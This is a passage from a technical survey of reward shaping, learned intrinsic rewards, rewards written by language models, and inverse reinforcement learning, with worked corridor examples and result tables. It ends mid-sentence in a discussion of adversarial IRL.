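A limited agent can do better on the designer's measure with a different reward, because it may never find the optimal policy for the designer's own reward. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) showed that another reward can make up for part of the agent's limitation.

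In one experiment by Sorg and colleagues, a simulated bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm. When it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer judges the bird by how many worms it eats. The bird learns a model of its surroundings and plans essentially as far ahead as it needs to, but it sees the worm only when standing on the same square, and it doesn't remember where it has already looked. Its reward is a weighted sum of two features. The first is 1 whenever the bird has just eaten. The second is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state, so this feature is close to 1 for an action the bird hasn't taken there in a long time. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights by simulation and compared the agents over 200,000 steps.

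| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designer's reward (eating only) | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Random moves | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Best reward found (0.147 for eating, 0.989 for neglected actions) | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Agent that keeps track of where the worm could be | 0.1153 | about 23,000 |

A likely reason for the result in the first row is that the bird keeps returning to where it last ate. The new worm is never there, and it doesn't move until the bird eats it. In the bird's model, an untried action also has no effect, so no other plan looks better. The reward for neglected actions makes the bird visit the other corridors.

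Potential-based shaping could not have helped this bird. The 1999 theorem holds for any transition probabilities, including the wrong ones in the bird's model, so an agent that solves its model exactly makes the same choices with or without shaping. The reward for neglected actions works because it changes the optimal policy.

A second version let the bird see the worm but limited how many steps it could plan ahead. Reaching the worm can take a plan of 8 steps, so the designer's reward was optimal when the limit was 8 or more. With a limit of 0, every reward led to random moves. In between, the best reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as at least two extra steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never gains from a reward other than the designer's, which would mean the benefit shrinks as agents improve.

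Shaping does help an agent that plans only d steps ahead. The shaping rewards along its plan add up to γᵈΦ(s_d) − Φ(s₀), and the second term is the same for every plan. The agent therefore behaves as if it had used Φ to estimate the value of the state where its plan stops. Game-playing programs use such estimates, called leaf-evaluation heuristics. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, showed that for many planners, rewards can reproduce the behaviour of every such heuristic and can also produce behaviour that no heuristic can.

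Searching for a reward is easier to justify if the reward it finds works in more than one environment. The 2010 experiments include two grids in which the agent's model is wrong for different reasons. In the first, two squares look the same, and in the second, a fan blows the agent away from the worm. The reward features included how badly the model had been predicting. With a reward tuned on the first grid, the agent earned 0.0782 worms per step on the second, compared with 0.0806 with a reward tuned on the second grid and 0.0335 with the designer's reward. Both grids came from the same researchers, who chose the features with such problems in mind, so this is encouraging but limited evidence.

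### An inner loop and an outer loop

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, point out that exhaustive search does not scale. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, had instead adjusted the reward gradually during the agent's lifetime. Later methods mostly do this with two loops. An inner loop trains a policy on the current reward, and an outer loop changes the reward to raise the designer's score for that policy.

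Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, start from a shaping reward f that somebody has already written and that may be good, useless or harmful. They learn how much weight to give it in each situation:

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + z(s,a) f(s,a)

Here r is the true reward and z is a neural network with parameters φ. The inner loop trains a policy with PPO on r̃. The outer loop adjusts φ to increase the true reward J that the policy earns, using the gradient

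∇J = E[∇ log π(a|s) Q(s,a)]

where both gradients are with respect to φ, and Q is the action value under the true reward. The difficulty is the first factor. The weights influence the policy only through training, so there is no direct formula for how the policy would change if the weights did. Hu and colleagues try three approximations. One gives the weights to the policy as an extra input, so that it responds to them directly. Another works out how the latest policy update depended on the weights, and the last carries this dependence forward through all the updates.

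Hu and colleagues tested the method on a cart that balances a pole for up to 200 steps, with a true reward of −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise. A helpful bonus of 0.1 for pushes that straighten the pole raised PPO from 170 steps to almost 200 in one version of the task, and the learned weights rose above their starting value of 1. They then reversed the sign of the bonus. Adding the reversed bonus directly kept performance low throughout training. With learned weights, which turned negative, two of the three approximations reached about 180 steps, close to PPO without shaping, when the agent could vary its force continuously.

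In both tests, a much simpler method that used a single weight for all situations learned faster than the network, because the bonus was either right everywhere or wrong everywhere. The network did best only when the bonus was right for a pole leaning one way and wrong for a pole leaning the other.

The outer loop also needs true reward. If the agent has never received any, its estimates of Q and the gradient are both zero, so the weights don't change. This is not a problem in the cart task, because every early failure produces a −1. In the corridor with the goal reward, the weights could not improve until the learner had reached square 4, either on its own or with the help of the original bonus. The weighted bonus is also not a potential-based reward, so only the outer loop protects the agent from the kind of trap that sent the bicycle in circles. Bahrpeyma lists as an open question how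 fast a shaping signal can change without making the learner unstable.

### Potentials learned from related tasks

If the outer loop learns a potential, the shaping does not change the optimal policy. Zou and colleagues learn a potential for a family of related tasks, such as mazes with different layouts. They aim to train a single network whose output is close to V* in every task, so that an agent starts a new task with a good potential.

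The network has two outputs for each state, a value V(s) and a set of advantages A(s,a), which it combines as

Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) − maxₐ′ A(s,a′)

For the best action, the last two terms cancel, so once Q equals Q*, V equals V*. In each round of training, the method draws a batch of tasks, collects experience in each with the shared network, and makes one Q-learning update per task. This gives a slightly different network for each task, and the shared network then moves closer to all of them.

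On a new task, the simplest option is to use V as a fixed potential for any learner. The other option is to keep adapting both V and the advantages. The learner trains the advantages on the shaped reward, then adds the largest one to V. This works because, after shaping with V, the best action has a value of V* − V, which is the error in V.

Zou and colleagues trained the network on poles of random lengths, in 500 rounds of 10 tasks, and tested it on 40 new tasks. The adapting version reached the maximum score after 4 updates, while a standard method that started from the same network weights but without shaping took 8. The fixed potential also helped learners that started from scratch. One of these chose the force from a continuous range, although the potential came from tasks with only two possible pushes. A potential depends only on states, so it can be reused when the actions change.

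These comparisons leave out the 5,000 task samples used to train the network. The method makes sense for someone who expects many similar tasks, each needing its own reward, because the network has to learn from other tasks before it can transfer to a new one.

### Rewards written by language models

The outer loop can also search without gradients. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, a language model, to write the reward as code. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the code of the simulated environment, and writes 16 reward functions. PPO trains a policy on each, and a fitness function, such as a simple test of success, scores the policies. GPT-4 then receives the best reward function and a record of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 more. Each search lasts five rounds, and the method runs five searches, so it can train 400 policies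 for one task.

The resulting rewards beat rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. The human rewards had one advantage, since the PPO settings had been tuned for them. But the model could test hundreds of candidates against the final measure of success, which was practical because the simulator sped up training by up to a thousand times.

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had far fewer attempts. It either wrote one reward or wrote one and revised it up to three times after short trial runs. The table gives the success rates, averaged over ten runs, in four small grid tasks such as DoorKey, where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

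| Task | No shaping | First attempt | After revision | Written by hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DoorKey (8 by 8) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In the last two tasks, the agent did best without any help. The rewards that failed often gave the agent credit for too many ordinary moves. One DoorKey reward gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles, succeeding about 5% of the time. Other rewards relied on misreadings of the environment's code, for instance confusing the numbers that stand for actions.

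Revision used up to 4,500 training episodes instead of 3,000, but the extra episodes do not explain the gains. With 4,500 episodes and no shaping, the agent solved DoorKey only 4.7% of the time. Much of the improvement came from the instructions. When the model was given only its scores and a request to do better, success on KeyCorridor stayed at 11.5%, while a list of common mistakes raised it to 70.7%. When the first attempt had the same full instructions as the revisions, the effect of revision across three models and two tasks ranged from a loss of 5.6 percentage points to a gain of 15.7, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5, reached 91% on DoorKey and 84% on KeyCorridor at the first attempt.

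The method failed on Hopper, a one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. An automatic check flagged any reward that gave high returns with few successes. Hopper has no definition of success, so the software recorded every run as a failure, and the check raised a false alarm each time. The model then removed useful parts of its reward. The agent ended with a return of 525, compared with 882 for an agent trained without shaping for the same total number of episodes.

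### What the search would cost in inverse reinforcement learning

People turn to IRL when they cannot write down a good measure of the task, so they usually have no fitness function either. Hopper shows the risk of running an outer loop on a score that doesn't fit the task. Demonstrations can supply a substitute, for example a score for how closely a trained policy matches the expert. Alternatively, IRL can first recover a reward to use as the score. Sapora and colleagues take this second approach, using an evolutionary search to find a potential.

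Searching during IRL also takes more computation, because many IRL methods already train a policy each time they update the reward. A method that made 100 updates and trained 400 policies in a search after each would train 40,000 policies, while a single search after IRL has finished would train 400. If the new reward then halves the computation needed for retraining, the single search breaks even after 800 retrainings, or sooner if the trial runs are short. This suits a reward that many people will reuse, or a simulator in which trials take little computation, but makes little sense for a robot that needs one policy.

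A free-form reward is also riskier in IRL, where the recovered reward is often the only record of the task. The bird gained from a reward that changed its optimal policy, and the designer could see the gain by counting worms. If a search replaces a recovered reward with one that has a different optimal policy, a stronger learner may end up doing something other than the task, and the designer has no independent count to reveal this. Shaping with a potential rules out the kind of change that helped the bird, but it preserves the optimal policy of the recovered reward.

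### A target policy instead of a score

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, avoid both the score and the training runs. They assume that the designer knows the transition probabilities and the policy that the agent should learn, as in the simplest setting in Ng and Russell's paper. A reward is correct if that policy is optimal under it. On a small grid with a goal and a lava square, only about 5,000 of 10 million random rewards were correct. Q-learning learned the target policy much faster under some of these 5,000 than under others.

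They look for rewards with two properties. One is a large action gap, which lets the learner tell the best action from the next best despite errors in its estimates. The other is a low *subjective discount*, the smallest discount γ̃ such that the target policy stays optimal for every discount from γ̃ up to the task's own γ. With a low value, an agent could be short-sighted and still act correctly. For a chosen γ̃, a linear programme finds the reward between −1 and 1 that maximises the smallest action gap in any state, at γ and γ̃ together.

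The requirement at γ̃ is the important difference from Ng and Russell's programme. Shaping leaves every gap at γ unchanged, but at a smaller discount the shaping terms no longer cancel, so the gaps change. In the corridor, for example, the goal reward gives a gap of at least 0.01 on every square only if the discount is about 0.24 or more. After shaping with V*, the reward does so even at a discount of zero.

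Sowerby and colleagues compared rewards on a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95. With a penalty of −1 per step, a wasted move at the far end adds one more penalty 59 steps later, so the gap in value between the right move and the wasted one is 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485. With a goal reward of 1, the same mistake only delays the reward by a step, and the gap is 20 times smaller, about 0.0024. The programme's solution combined the two, with −1 per step and 1 at the goal, which gave a gap of 0.0509. The agent learned much faster with the penalty or the combined reward than with the goal reward, as they expected.

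The gap cannot be the whole explanation, though, because it does not depend on the learner's starting estimates. Multiplying the goal reward by 20 would give the same gap as the penalty, but it would not help a Q-learner that starts at zero find the goal. The subjective discount does not depend on the starting estimates either. In the five-square corridor, a gap of 0.01 requires a discount of about 0.32 with the step penalty, which is higher than with the goal reward, yet that Q-learner learns far more easily from the penalty.

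Rewards for intermediate steps gave mixed results. Giving every third state of the chain a slightly smaller penalty, −0.7 instead of −1, made learning slower than having no subgoals. The programme's subgoal rewards, which rose towards the goal, made it faster. When every state had its own reward, the programme's choice needed a discount of only 0.21, while another dense reward with almost no action gap was much worse to learn from. On the lava grid, learning was fastest at an intermediate subjective discount, not the lowest one.

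Of the searches for good rewards, this method comes closest to Ng and Russell's question, because it looks among the rewards that fit a known policy for one that is easy to learn from. It works only where a computer can list the states and the policy is already known. Because the policy is known, the reward is useful mainly if the environment later changes. Sowerby and colleagues measured learning only in the environments for which they had chosen the rewards.

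## From 2015: demonstrations as shaping, and inverse reinforcement learning with shorter planning

Sowerby and colleagues needed the expert's action in every state to design a reward that was easy to learn from. A few recorded demonstrations are much easier to obtain, and from 2015 researchers used them to speed up training. Some turned demonstrations into shaping for a task whose reward they already knew. Others worked on IRL, where the reward is unknown, and sped up the inner loop by planning only a few steps ahead or by starting the learner in states the expert had visited.

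### Similarity to a demonstration as a potential

In 2015, Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, considered a designer who can write a sparse reward, such as a signal for reaching the goal, and who also has a few demonstrations that may be imperfect. The learner trains on the sparse reward and uses the demonstrations only to guide its exploration, through a potential that depends on the state and the action:

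Φ(s,a) = max exp(−½ (s − s_d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − s_d))

The maximum runs over the demonstrated states s_d in which the demonstrator took action a. The potential is 1 for a demonstrated state-action pair and falls towards 0 as the state gets further from the nearest state where the demonstrator took that action. The matrix Σ is a constant σ times the identity matrix, and sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. With σ = 0.2 and every state variable scaled to run from 0 to 1, a state that differs from a demonstrated state by half the range of one variable still has a similarity of 0.54.

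The learner can use this potential to set its starting estimates, to shape the reward, or both. In the corridor, a demonstration that walks right assigns a potential of 1 to moving right on squares 0 to 3 and a potential of 0 to moving left. A Q-learner that uses these potentials as its starting estimates walks straight to square 4 on its first attempt.

Shaping with the same potential is riskier, because it lowers the value of each action by that action's own potential. On square 0, the value of moving right under the optimal policy falls from 0.729 to −0.271, while the value of moving left stays at 0.656. A learner that compares these values directly will move left, so it has to add the potential back before it chooses. Starting estimates carry no such risk as long as the learner keeps trying every action, because experience eventually overwrites them.

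Brys and colleagues compared their method with plain learning, with a decision tree trained to copy the demonstrations, and with HAT, an earlier method that initially favors the actions such a tree recommends. The first task was balancing a pole on a cart, and the demonstrator was a nearly optimal agent that made 5% of its moves at random. After one demonstration of 128 steps, the learner with the similarity potential improved much faster than the plain learner. HAT did worse, because 128 steps were too few to build a useful tree. With demonstrations of up to 4,096 steps, HAT did better than the similarity potential, because the tree smoothed out the random moves while the potential encouraged the learner to repeat them.

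The second task was a version of the video game Super Mario, for which four demonstrators each gave one demonstration. Their average scores ranged from 962 points for a poorly trained agent to 2,619 for a nearly optimal one, and a human averaged 1,924. With every demonstrator, agents using the similarity potential learned at least as fast as those using the other methods, and the final policies were about equally good. In the pole task, using the potential for both the starting estimates and shaping gave the best results. In Mario, using it for the starting estimates alone worked better. Brys and colleagues note that their Mario agent sees only part of the game's state, which can cause odd behaviour. The reversed preferences in the corridor suggest another possible cause.

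### A recovered reward as a potential

A similarity potential keeps every demonstrated move, including contradictory ones. A year later, Suay, Brys and colleagues, in *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to summarise the demonstrations first. They used an IRL method that needs no model of the environment to learn a reward R_IRL(s), a weighted sum of state features. They then used this reward as a potential, while the learner still trained on the task's own reward.

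In the simpler version, Φ(s) = R_IRL(s) throughout training. This potential depends only on the state, so the 1999 theorem applies. But a reward may not make a good potential. A potential helps when it reflects how much reward lies ahead, while a reward reflects only the present state. The corridor's goal reward would be useless as a potential because it is flat on squares 0 to 3. The method therefore depends on the IRL step returning a reward that rises gradually along the demonstrated route.

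The other version uses Harutyunyan and colleagues' conversion to turn R_IRL into a changing potential. This in effect adds R_IRL to the task's reward and can change the optimal policy, so this version doesn't have the guarantee that Suay and colleagues claimed for it.

They tested both in a maze, where the agent loses a point per step and ten for hitting a wall, and in Mario with 27 state variables. Each task had ten human demonstrations. The table shows how many episodes each learner took to pass the demonstrator's average score, and its total reward over all episodes (150 in the maze, 20,000 in Mario).

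| Learner | Maze, episodes to pass | Maze, total reward | Mario, episodes to pass | Mario, total reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No demonstrations | 110 | −151,526 | 11,000 | 20.1 million |
| Recovered reward as fixed potential | 90 | −93,592 | 10,000 | 22.3 million |
| Recovered reward with changing potential | 115 | −113,689 | 4,000 | 25.7 million |
| Similarity potential | 136 | −159,635 | 12,000 | 22.3 million |
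| HAT | 135 | −150,141 | never | 13.3 million |

The fixed potential was best in the maze but only slightly better than no demonstrations in Mario. It also made the first maze episode much worse, at −7,973 points against −3,730 without demonstrations. The changing potential was by far the fastest in Mario, but the learner there was also following a second reward that might have changed its goal. In practice, its final score of 1,399 was close to the plain learner's 1,410. The similarity potential and HAT finished lower, at 1,268 and 867. An earlier comparison by the same group, *Reward Shaping by Demonstration* (Suay, Brys and colleagues, 2015), found that similarity captures local detail well, while the IRL potential can cope better with bad demonstrations.

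### Demonstrated states as moving goals

Both methods above need a way to generalise from demonstrated states to others. Wang, Warnell and Stone (2023), in *D-Shape*, use a distance instead, and need only one demonstration that records states without actions. At each time step the agent's goal g is the next state in the demonstration. The goal becomes part of what the agent observes, and the potential is minus the distance from the agent's state to the goal:

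Φ(s,g) = −d(s,g)

Suppose the agent in the corridor is on square 1 and the next demonstrated square is 2, so the potential is −1. If it moves right, the goal moves to square 3 and the potential stays at −1, so the shaping reward is 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1. If it moves left, it is three squares from the new goal, and the shaping reward is 0.9 × (−3) + 1 = −1.7. The agent therefore learns to keep pace with the demonstration.

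D-Shape also reuses experience by relabelling it. It treats pairs of consecutive states that the agent reached as if they had been the goals and recalculates the shaping reward, leaving the task's reward unchanged. Wang and colleagues proved that an optimal policy for this enlarged problem is also optimal for the original task, whichever training goal it is given. A demonstration that ends in the wrong place can therefore slow the agent's learning but can't change the optimal behaviour.

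They tested D-Shape on empty square grids with sides of 10, 20 and 30, with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the far corner. With an optimal demonstration, D-Shape learned faster than plain Q-learning, an adapted similarity potential and two other ways of using the demonstration. It also reached the optimal return with demonstrations that stopped 2, 4 or 6 steps from the goal (4, 8 or 12 on the largest grid). Adding the distance as a penalty also worked with a well-chosen weight, but at a weight of 25 the learner moved away from the optimal return. Most of D-Shape's advantage came from the shaping, and most of the rest from relabelling. These grids suit the method because, without obstacles, the distance between squares is also the number of steps between them. In a maze, the method could lead the agent into a dead end.

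All of these methods need a task reward, because the potential only speeds up learning and the reward determines what the agent finally learns. Someone who uses IRL because they have no reward can't apply these methods directly, though a recovered reward could replace the missing one, as in Sapora and colleagues' later work.

### Looking only a few steps ahead

In *Between Imitation and Intention Learning*, MacGlashan and Littman left the reward unknown and changed the planner inside IRL. Standard IRL assumes that the expert plans for the whole task. They replaced this planner with a receding-horizon controller, which looks h steps ahead, takes the first action of the best plan it finds, and plans again from the next state. Its values follow the Bellman equation for h steps:

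Vʰ(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γVʰ⁻¹(s′)], with V⁰ = 0

Like maximum-entropy IRL, their method then looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable, assuming that actions with higher h-step values are more likely. With a large h, this is ordinary IRL. At h = 0 the planner cannot look ahead, so they let the reward depend on the action. The reward then directly represents a preference for each action, and learning it amounts to copying the expert.

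In between, the short look-ahead affects which reward the method returns. As with Sorg and colleagues' planning agents, shaping changes the choices of a planner that looks only h steps ahead, because the potential of the state where a plan stops counts towards that plan's return. Demonstrations can therefore distinguish a reward from its shaped versions, which they can't do when planning covers the whole task. In the corridor with h = 2, a planner with the goal reward finds no reward within two steps of squares 0 and 1, so it goes left or right there with equal probability. A demonstration that always goes right is fairly improbable under that reward. After shaping with V*, the same planner prefers to go right on every square, so the demonstration becomes more probable. The fitting therefore favours rewards that carry information about distant consequences, which partly answers Ng and Russell's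 question.

MacGlashan and Littman point out that at h = 1, a reward with the same structure as the expert's value function can reproduce the expert's behaviour. Their first experiment showed a similar effect at h = 6. The expert moved through a 30 by 30 grid towards a blue cell worth 1 and avoided red, green and purple cells worth −10. The recovered reward looked more like the smooth value function than the expert's real reward, which was zero almost everywhere.

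They trained on four demonstrations and tested from two new starting positions, then with the blue cell in a new place. The table shows how many bad cells the agent hit on the way.

| Method | New start 1 | New start 2 | New goal | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree that copies actions | 1 | 4 | failed | 0.27 s |
| IRL, h = 0 | failed | failed | failed | 0.40 s |
| IRL, h = 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.83 s |
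| IRL, h = 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.68 s |
| IRL, h = 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 s |

One step of look-ahead was enough to reach the goal every time, with about a tenth of the computation of full planning. However, the short-horizon versions could use the distance to the nearest cell of each colour in their reward, while the 45-step version could use only the colour of the current cell. A weight on the distance to blue is already close to a potential, so the method only had to find the right weights to get good shaping.

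In the mountain car task, the car in the demonstration drove forward from the top of the back slope, without the rocking it needs to escape from the bottom. Copying the demonstration failed, but with h = 1 the car escaped in 147 steps, because the recovered reward drew a slow car towards the back slope, where the demonstration had started. Looking further ahead helped much more in a lunar landing game. The craft landed from a distant start in 242 steps with h = 1 and in 72 with h = 5, though training time rose from 1.67 to 29.5 seconds. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with h, and the planner also requires the transition probabilities.

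A reward that works for a short-sighted planner can fail for one that plans further ahead. Give the corridor rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for entering squares 1 to 4, and nothing for square 0. A planner with h = 1 always moves right, so these rewards explain the demonstration. An agent that plans for the whole task with γ = 0.9 will never finish, because from square 3, entering the goal earns 4, while going back and forth between squares 2 and 3 earns (2 + 0.9 × 3)/0.19 ≈ 24.7. Unlike potential-based shaping, short-horizon IRL doesn't subtract the potential of the state the agent leaves, so it can recover a reward with the same flaw as the bicycle reward.

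### Short horizons in larger tasks

*Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) extended the idea to simulated robots and other tasks with continuous actions. At each time step, the method samples many sequences of K actions in a simulator instead of listing every plan. It gives more weight to sequences with a low cost (negative reward) under the current estimate, and compares the resulting states with the next K states of the demonstrations. It then updates the cost, takes one action, and repeats from the new state. Because every sampled sequence starts from the current state, the simulator must be able to return to that state repeatedly.

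They varied K for Hopper, the one-legged robot, in episodes of 1,000 steps. With K = 5 the score rose quickly and then stuck at about 1,100. With K = 20 it reached 3,072 and was stable above 3,000 in under a million steps. With K = 100 it reached 3,083, but took more than ten million steps to stabilise. In principle a reward can make up for any short horizon, but at K = 5 the method didn't find one that did.

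Across six tasks, the method performed about as well as the best competitor in most noise-free settings and clearly better when random noise disturbed the controls. On Hopper with the most noise, it earned 96% of the expert's return, against 43% for that competitor. The noise results don't isolate the benefit of the short horizon, because this method models control noise explicitly and the others do not. On a driving task with camera images and no noise, it earned 40% of the expert's return, while the competitor earned 9%. Xu and colleagues also trained new policies on the recovered costs in noisier versions of the tasks, and most of these policies kept more of their performance than the competitors' policies did. They warn that planning locally may tie the cost to the optimiser used, and leave open whether the cost would work with another.

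### A shorter horizon against overfitting

A short horizon can also improve the policy that IRL produces when there are few demonstrations. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an expert who plans with discount γ₀ and an IRL method that uses a smaller discount γ̂. (Their effective horizon is the one a designer chooses for IRL, unlike that of Laidlaw and colleagues, which measures how hard a task is.) With N demonstrated pairs of state and action, they bound the loss in value, with high probability, by

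2R_max/(1 − γ̂)² × √(L/2N) + (γ₀ − γ̂)R_max/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂))

R_max is the largest possible reward, and L grows with the logarithm of the number of policies that can be optimal at discount γ̂. The first term is the error from learning the reward from limited data, and it grows with γ̂. The second is the loss from planning with the wrong discount, and it shrinks to zero as γ̂ approaches γ₀. An intermediate γ̂ may therefore be best, but the bound is too loose to identify it. With γ₀ = 0.99 and γ̂ = 0.9, the second term alone is 90R_max, and no policy can lose more than 100R_max.

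The argument that a short horizon prevents overfitting assumes that fewer policies can be optimal at a small discount factor. Xu and colleagues prove that the set of such policies grows with the discount factor, from one policy at γ̂ = 0 to a number exponential in the number of states. But there is a single policy at γ̂ = 0 only if all candidate rewards give the same best immediate action in each state. If the reward can favour any action in any state, every policy is optimal for some reward at γ̂ = 0, as in MacGlashan and Littman's case of copying. A short horizon therefore simplifies the problem only if something else also restricts the reward.

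The experiments are more convincing than the bound. Xu and colleagues ran Ng and Russell's linear programme and maximum-entropy IRL on four kinds of small grid task, with γ₀ = 0.99. For each amount of data, they counted the states in which the resulting policy chose a different action from the expert. The best discount was always below 0.99, and as the data increased it first fell and then rose. With very little data, a long horizon helps the method guess what to do in states the expert never visited. With a moderate amount, overfitting matters more, and with plenty it matters less. Choosing the discount by testing candidates on a held-out 20% of the demonstrations gave results close to those from the best discount in hindsight.

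The recovered reward belongs with the discount that produced it. Every reward that fits the expert at discount γ̂ has the form

R(s,a) = V(s) − γ̂E[V(s′)] − ζ(s,a)

where V is any function of the state and ζ is a penalty that is zero for the expert's actions and at least zero for others. The first two terms are potential-based shaping at discount γ̂. A learner that later trains with a larger discount γ receives, on top of the correct shaping for γ, an extra (γ − γ̂)E[V(s′)] at every step, a mismatch that can make it stay in valuable states instead of finishing. Xu and colleagues avoid this by keeping the pair together, but anyone who wants to retrain on the reward with the true discount can't assume that it still describes the task. Their tests also count wrong actions, not the steps a new learner needs.

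### Starting where the expert has been

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, made the inner loop more efficient without changing the horizon or the reward. They proved that for some tasks the usual IRL algorithms need on the order of |A|^T interactions to learn a policy whose return falls short of the expert's by at most half the maximum possible return, where |A| is the number of actions and T the length of an episode. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a tree of choices where the expert always turns left. A candidate reward can put +1 on the leaf the expert reaches and another +1 on a random leaf, and a learner maximising this reward has to search the whole tree.

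The search is unnecessary because IRL only needs a policy as good as the expert's, and the demonstrations show which states such a policy visits. Swamy and colleagues therefore start the learner in those states. One of their algorithms, MMDP, works backwards from the end of the task. It trains a policy for the last step, starting from states the expert reached just before the end, then fixes that policy and repeats this for the step before. The lock from the effective-horizon experiments has two buttons and takes ten presses. Trying both buttons at each stage takes 20 short attempts, while a search from the beginning may need all 1,024 sequences.

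For each stage, MMDP needs a number of interactions of at most order

log(|Π||F|/δ) × T³|A|²/ε²

where |Π| and |F| are the numbers of candidate policies and rewards, ε is the allowed error, and δ is the probability of failure. With two actions and T = 50, |A|^T is about 10¹⁵, while T³|A|² is 500,000 at each of the 50 stages. The guarantee assumes that the set of policies includes the expert's and the set of rewards includes the true one. It also assumes that the learner can start in any state the expert visited. A simulator usually allows this, but a physical robot usually doesn't.

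The drawback is that a learner trained only from the expert's states may do badly once an early mistake takes it somewhere else. In the worst case the loss grows with T², as it does for copying. MMDP still has an advantage over copying because it accounts for the consequences of later steps. Suppose the reward comes from staying in the top two of three rows, and the expert always stays in the middle. If the policy for the second step sometimes slips down a row, a copier still goes straight on the first step and loses reward for the rest of the episode whenever the slip happens. MMDP goes up first, so a slip only takes it to the middle row and it loses no reward.

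To limit accumulated errors, a practical version called FILTER starts some episodes in the expert's states and others in the usual way. With 25 demonstrations per task, it found strong policies faster than an improved version of GAIL in four of five simulated tasks. Starting half the episodes in expert states worked best for walking and running, and starting all of them there worked best in mazes, where exploration is hardest. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) uses the same information without resets, by adding the expert's recorded moves to the learner's replay buffer and using the expert's next action to estimate the value of the state that follows. This also sped up learning on simulated robots.

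Neither method makes IRL favor rewards that are easier to learn from. FILTER still compares the expert's return with the learner's, and that comparison gives the same result for every shaped version of a reward. Someone who later retrains on the recovered reward from ordinary starting states may have to do all the exploration that the resets avoided. Resetting to the expert's states again would help only if those states are still on a good route, which is doubtful when someone is retraining because the environment has changed.

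## From 2017: the conflict between easy rewards and transferable rewards

People usually retrain on a recovered reward because something has changed, such as the layout of a maze or the legs of a robot. The reward that is easiest to learn from in the old environment can be wrong in the new one. Work in 2017 on methods that use a classifier's output as the reward made this conflict clear.

### A classifier as the reward

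Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), asked why someone who only wants the expert's behaviour should learn a reward first. They proved that if maximum-entropy IRL puts no restriction on the reward, a policy trained on the learned reward visits each state, and takes each action there, as often as the expert does, with later visits counting for less. A method can therefore aim to match these visit frequencies directly, without learning a reward first.

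GAIL trains a classifier D(s,a) to estimate the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner rather than the expert. The learner minimizes log D(s,a), which is lowest for pairs that look like the expert's. Training alternates between improving the classifier on new data and improving the policy against the new classifier.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while directly copying the expert's actions never passed 60% of the expert's performance. GAIL needs few demonstrations, but it needs about as much interaction with the environment as it took to train the expert from the true reward.

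It also doesn't produce a usable reward. Once the learner behaves like the expert, the best classifier outputs 0.5 for every state-action pair, so every action gets the same reward.

### The expert's advantage as a reward

Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine wanted a reward that people could reuse. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they gave the classifier a fixed form:

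D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

Here D is the probability that the pair came from the expert, so its meaning is the reverse of GAIL's. The learner's own policy π is known, and only the function f has to be learned. The learner trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D). Both logarithms contain the same denominator, which cancels and leaves

f(s,a) − log π(a|s)

The second term is the bonus for random behaviour in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, so f is the reward. Finn and colleagues had earlier proposed a classifier of this form for whole trajectories, but Fu and colleagues found it too noisy to learn well. They called their own method adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL.

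When training succeeds, π equals the expert's policy π_E and the classifier outputs 0.5 everywhere. The formula for D then requires exp(f) = π_E(a|s), so

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s)

The second equality is the maximum-entropy formula for the expert's policy, with the bonus included in Q* and V*. So f is the expert's advantage, which is the true reward after shaping with V*, averaged over the possible next states. A learner with no foresight can follow it. But f is also log π, the trivial answer to Ng and Russell's question, because it only restates the expert's policy.

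### Swapping the buttons

The corridor shows what goes wrong. Leaving out the bonus for randomness, the advantage of pressing right is 0 on every square, and the advantages of pressing left on squares 0 to 3 are −0.073, −0.154, −0.171 and −0.19. Suppose IRL has stored these eight numbers, one for each square and button, and somebody then swaps the buttons. To reach the goal from square 0, the agent now has to press left four times, which earns

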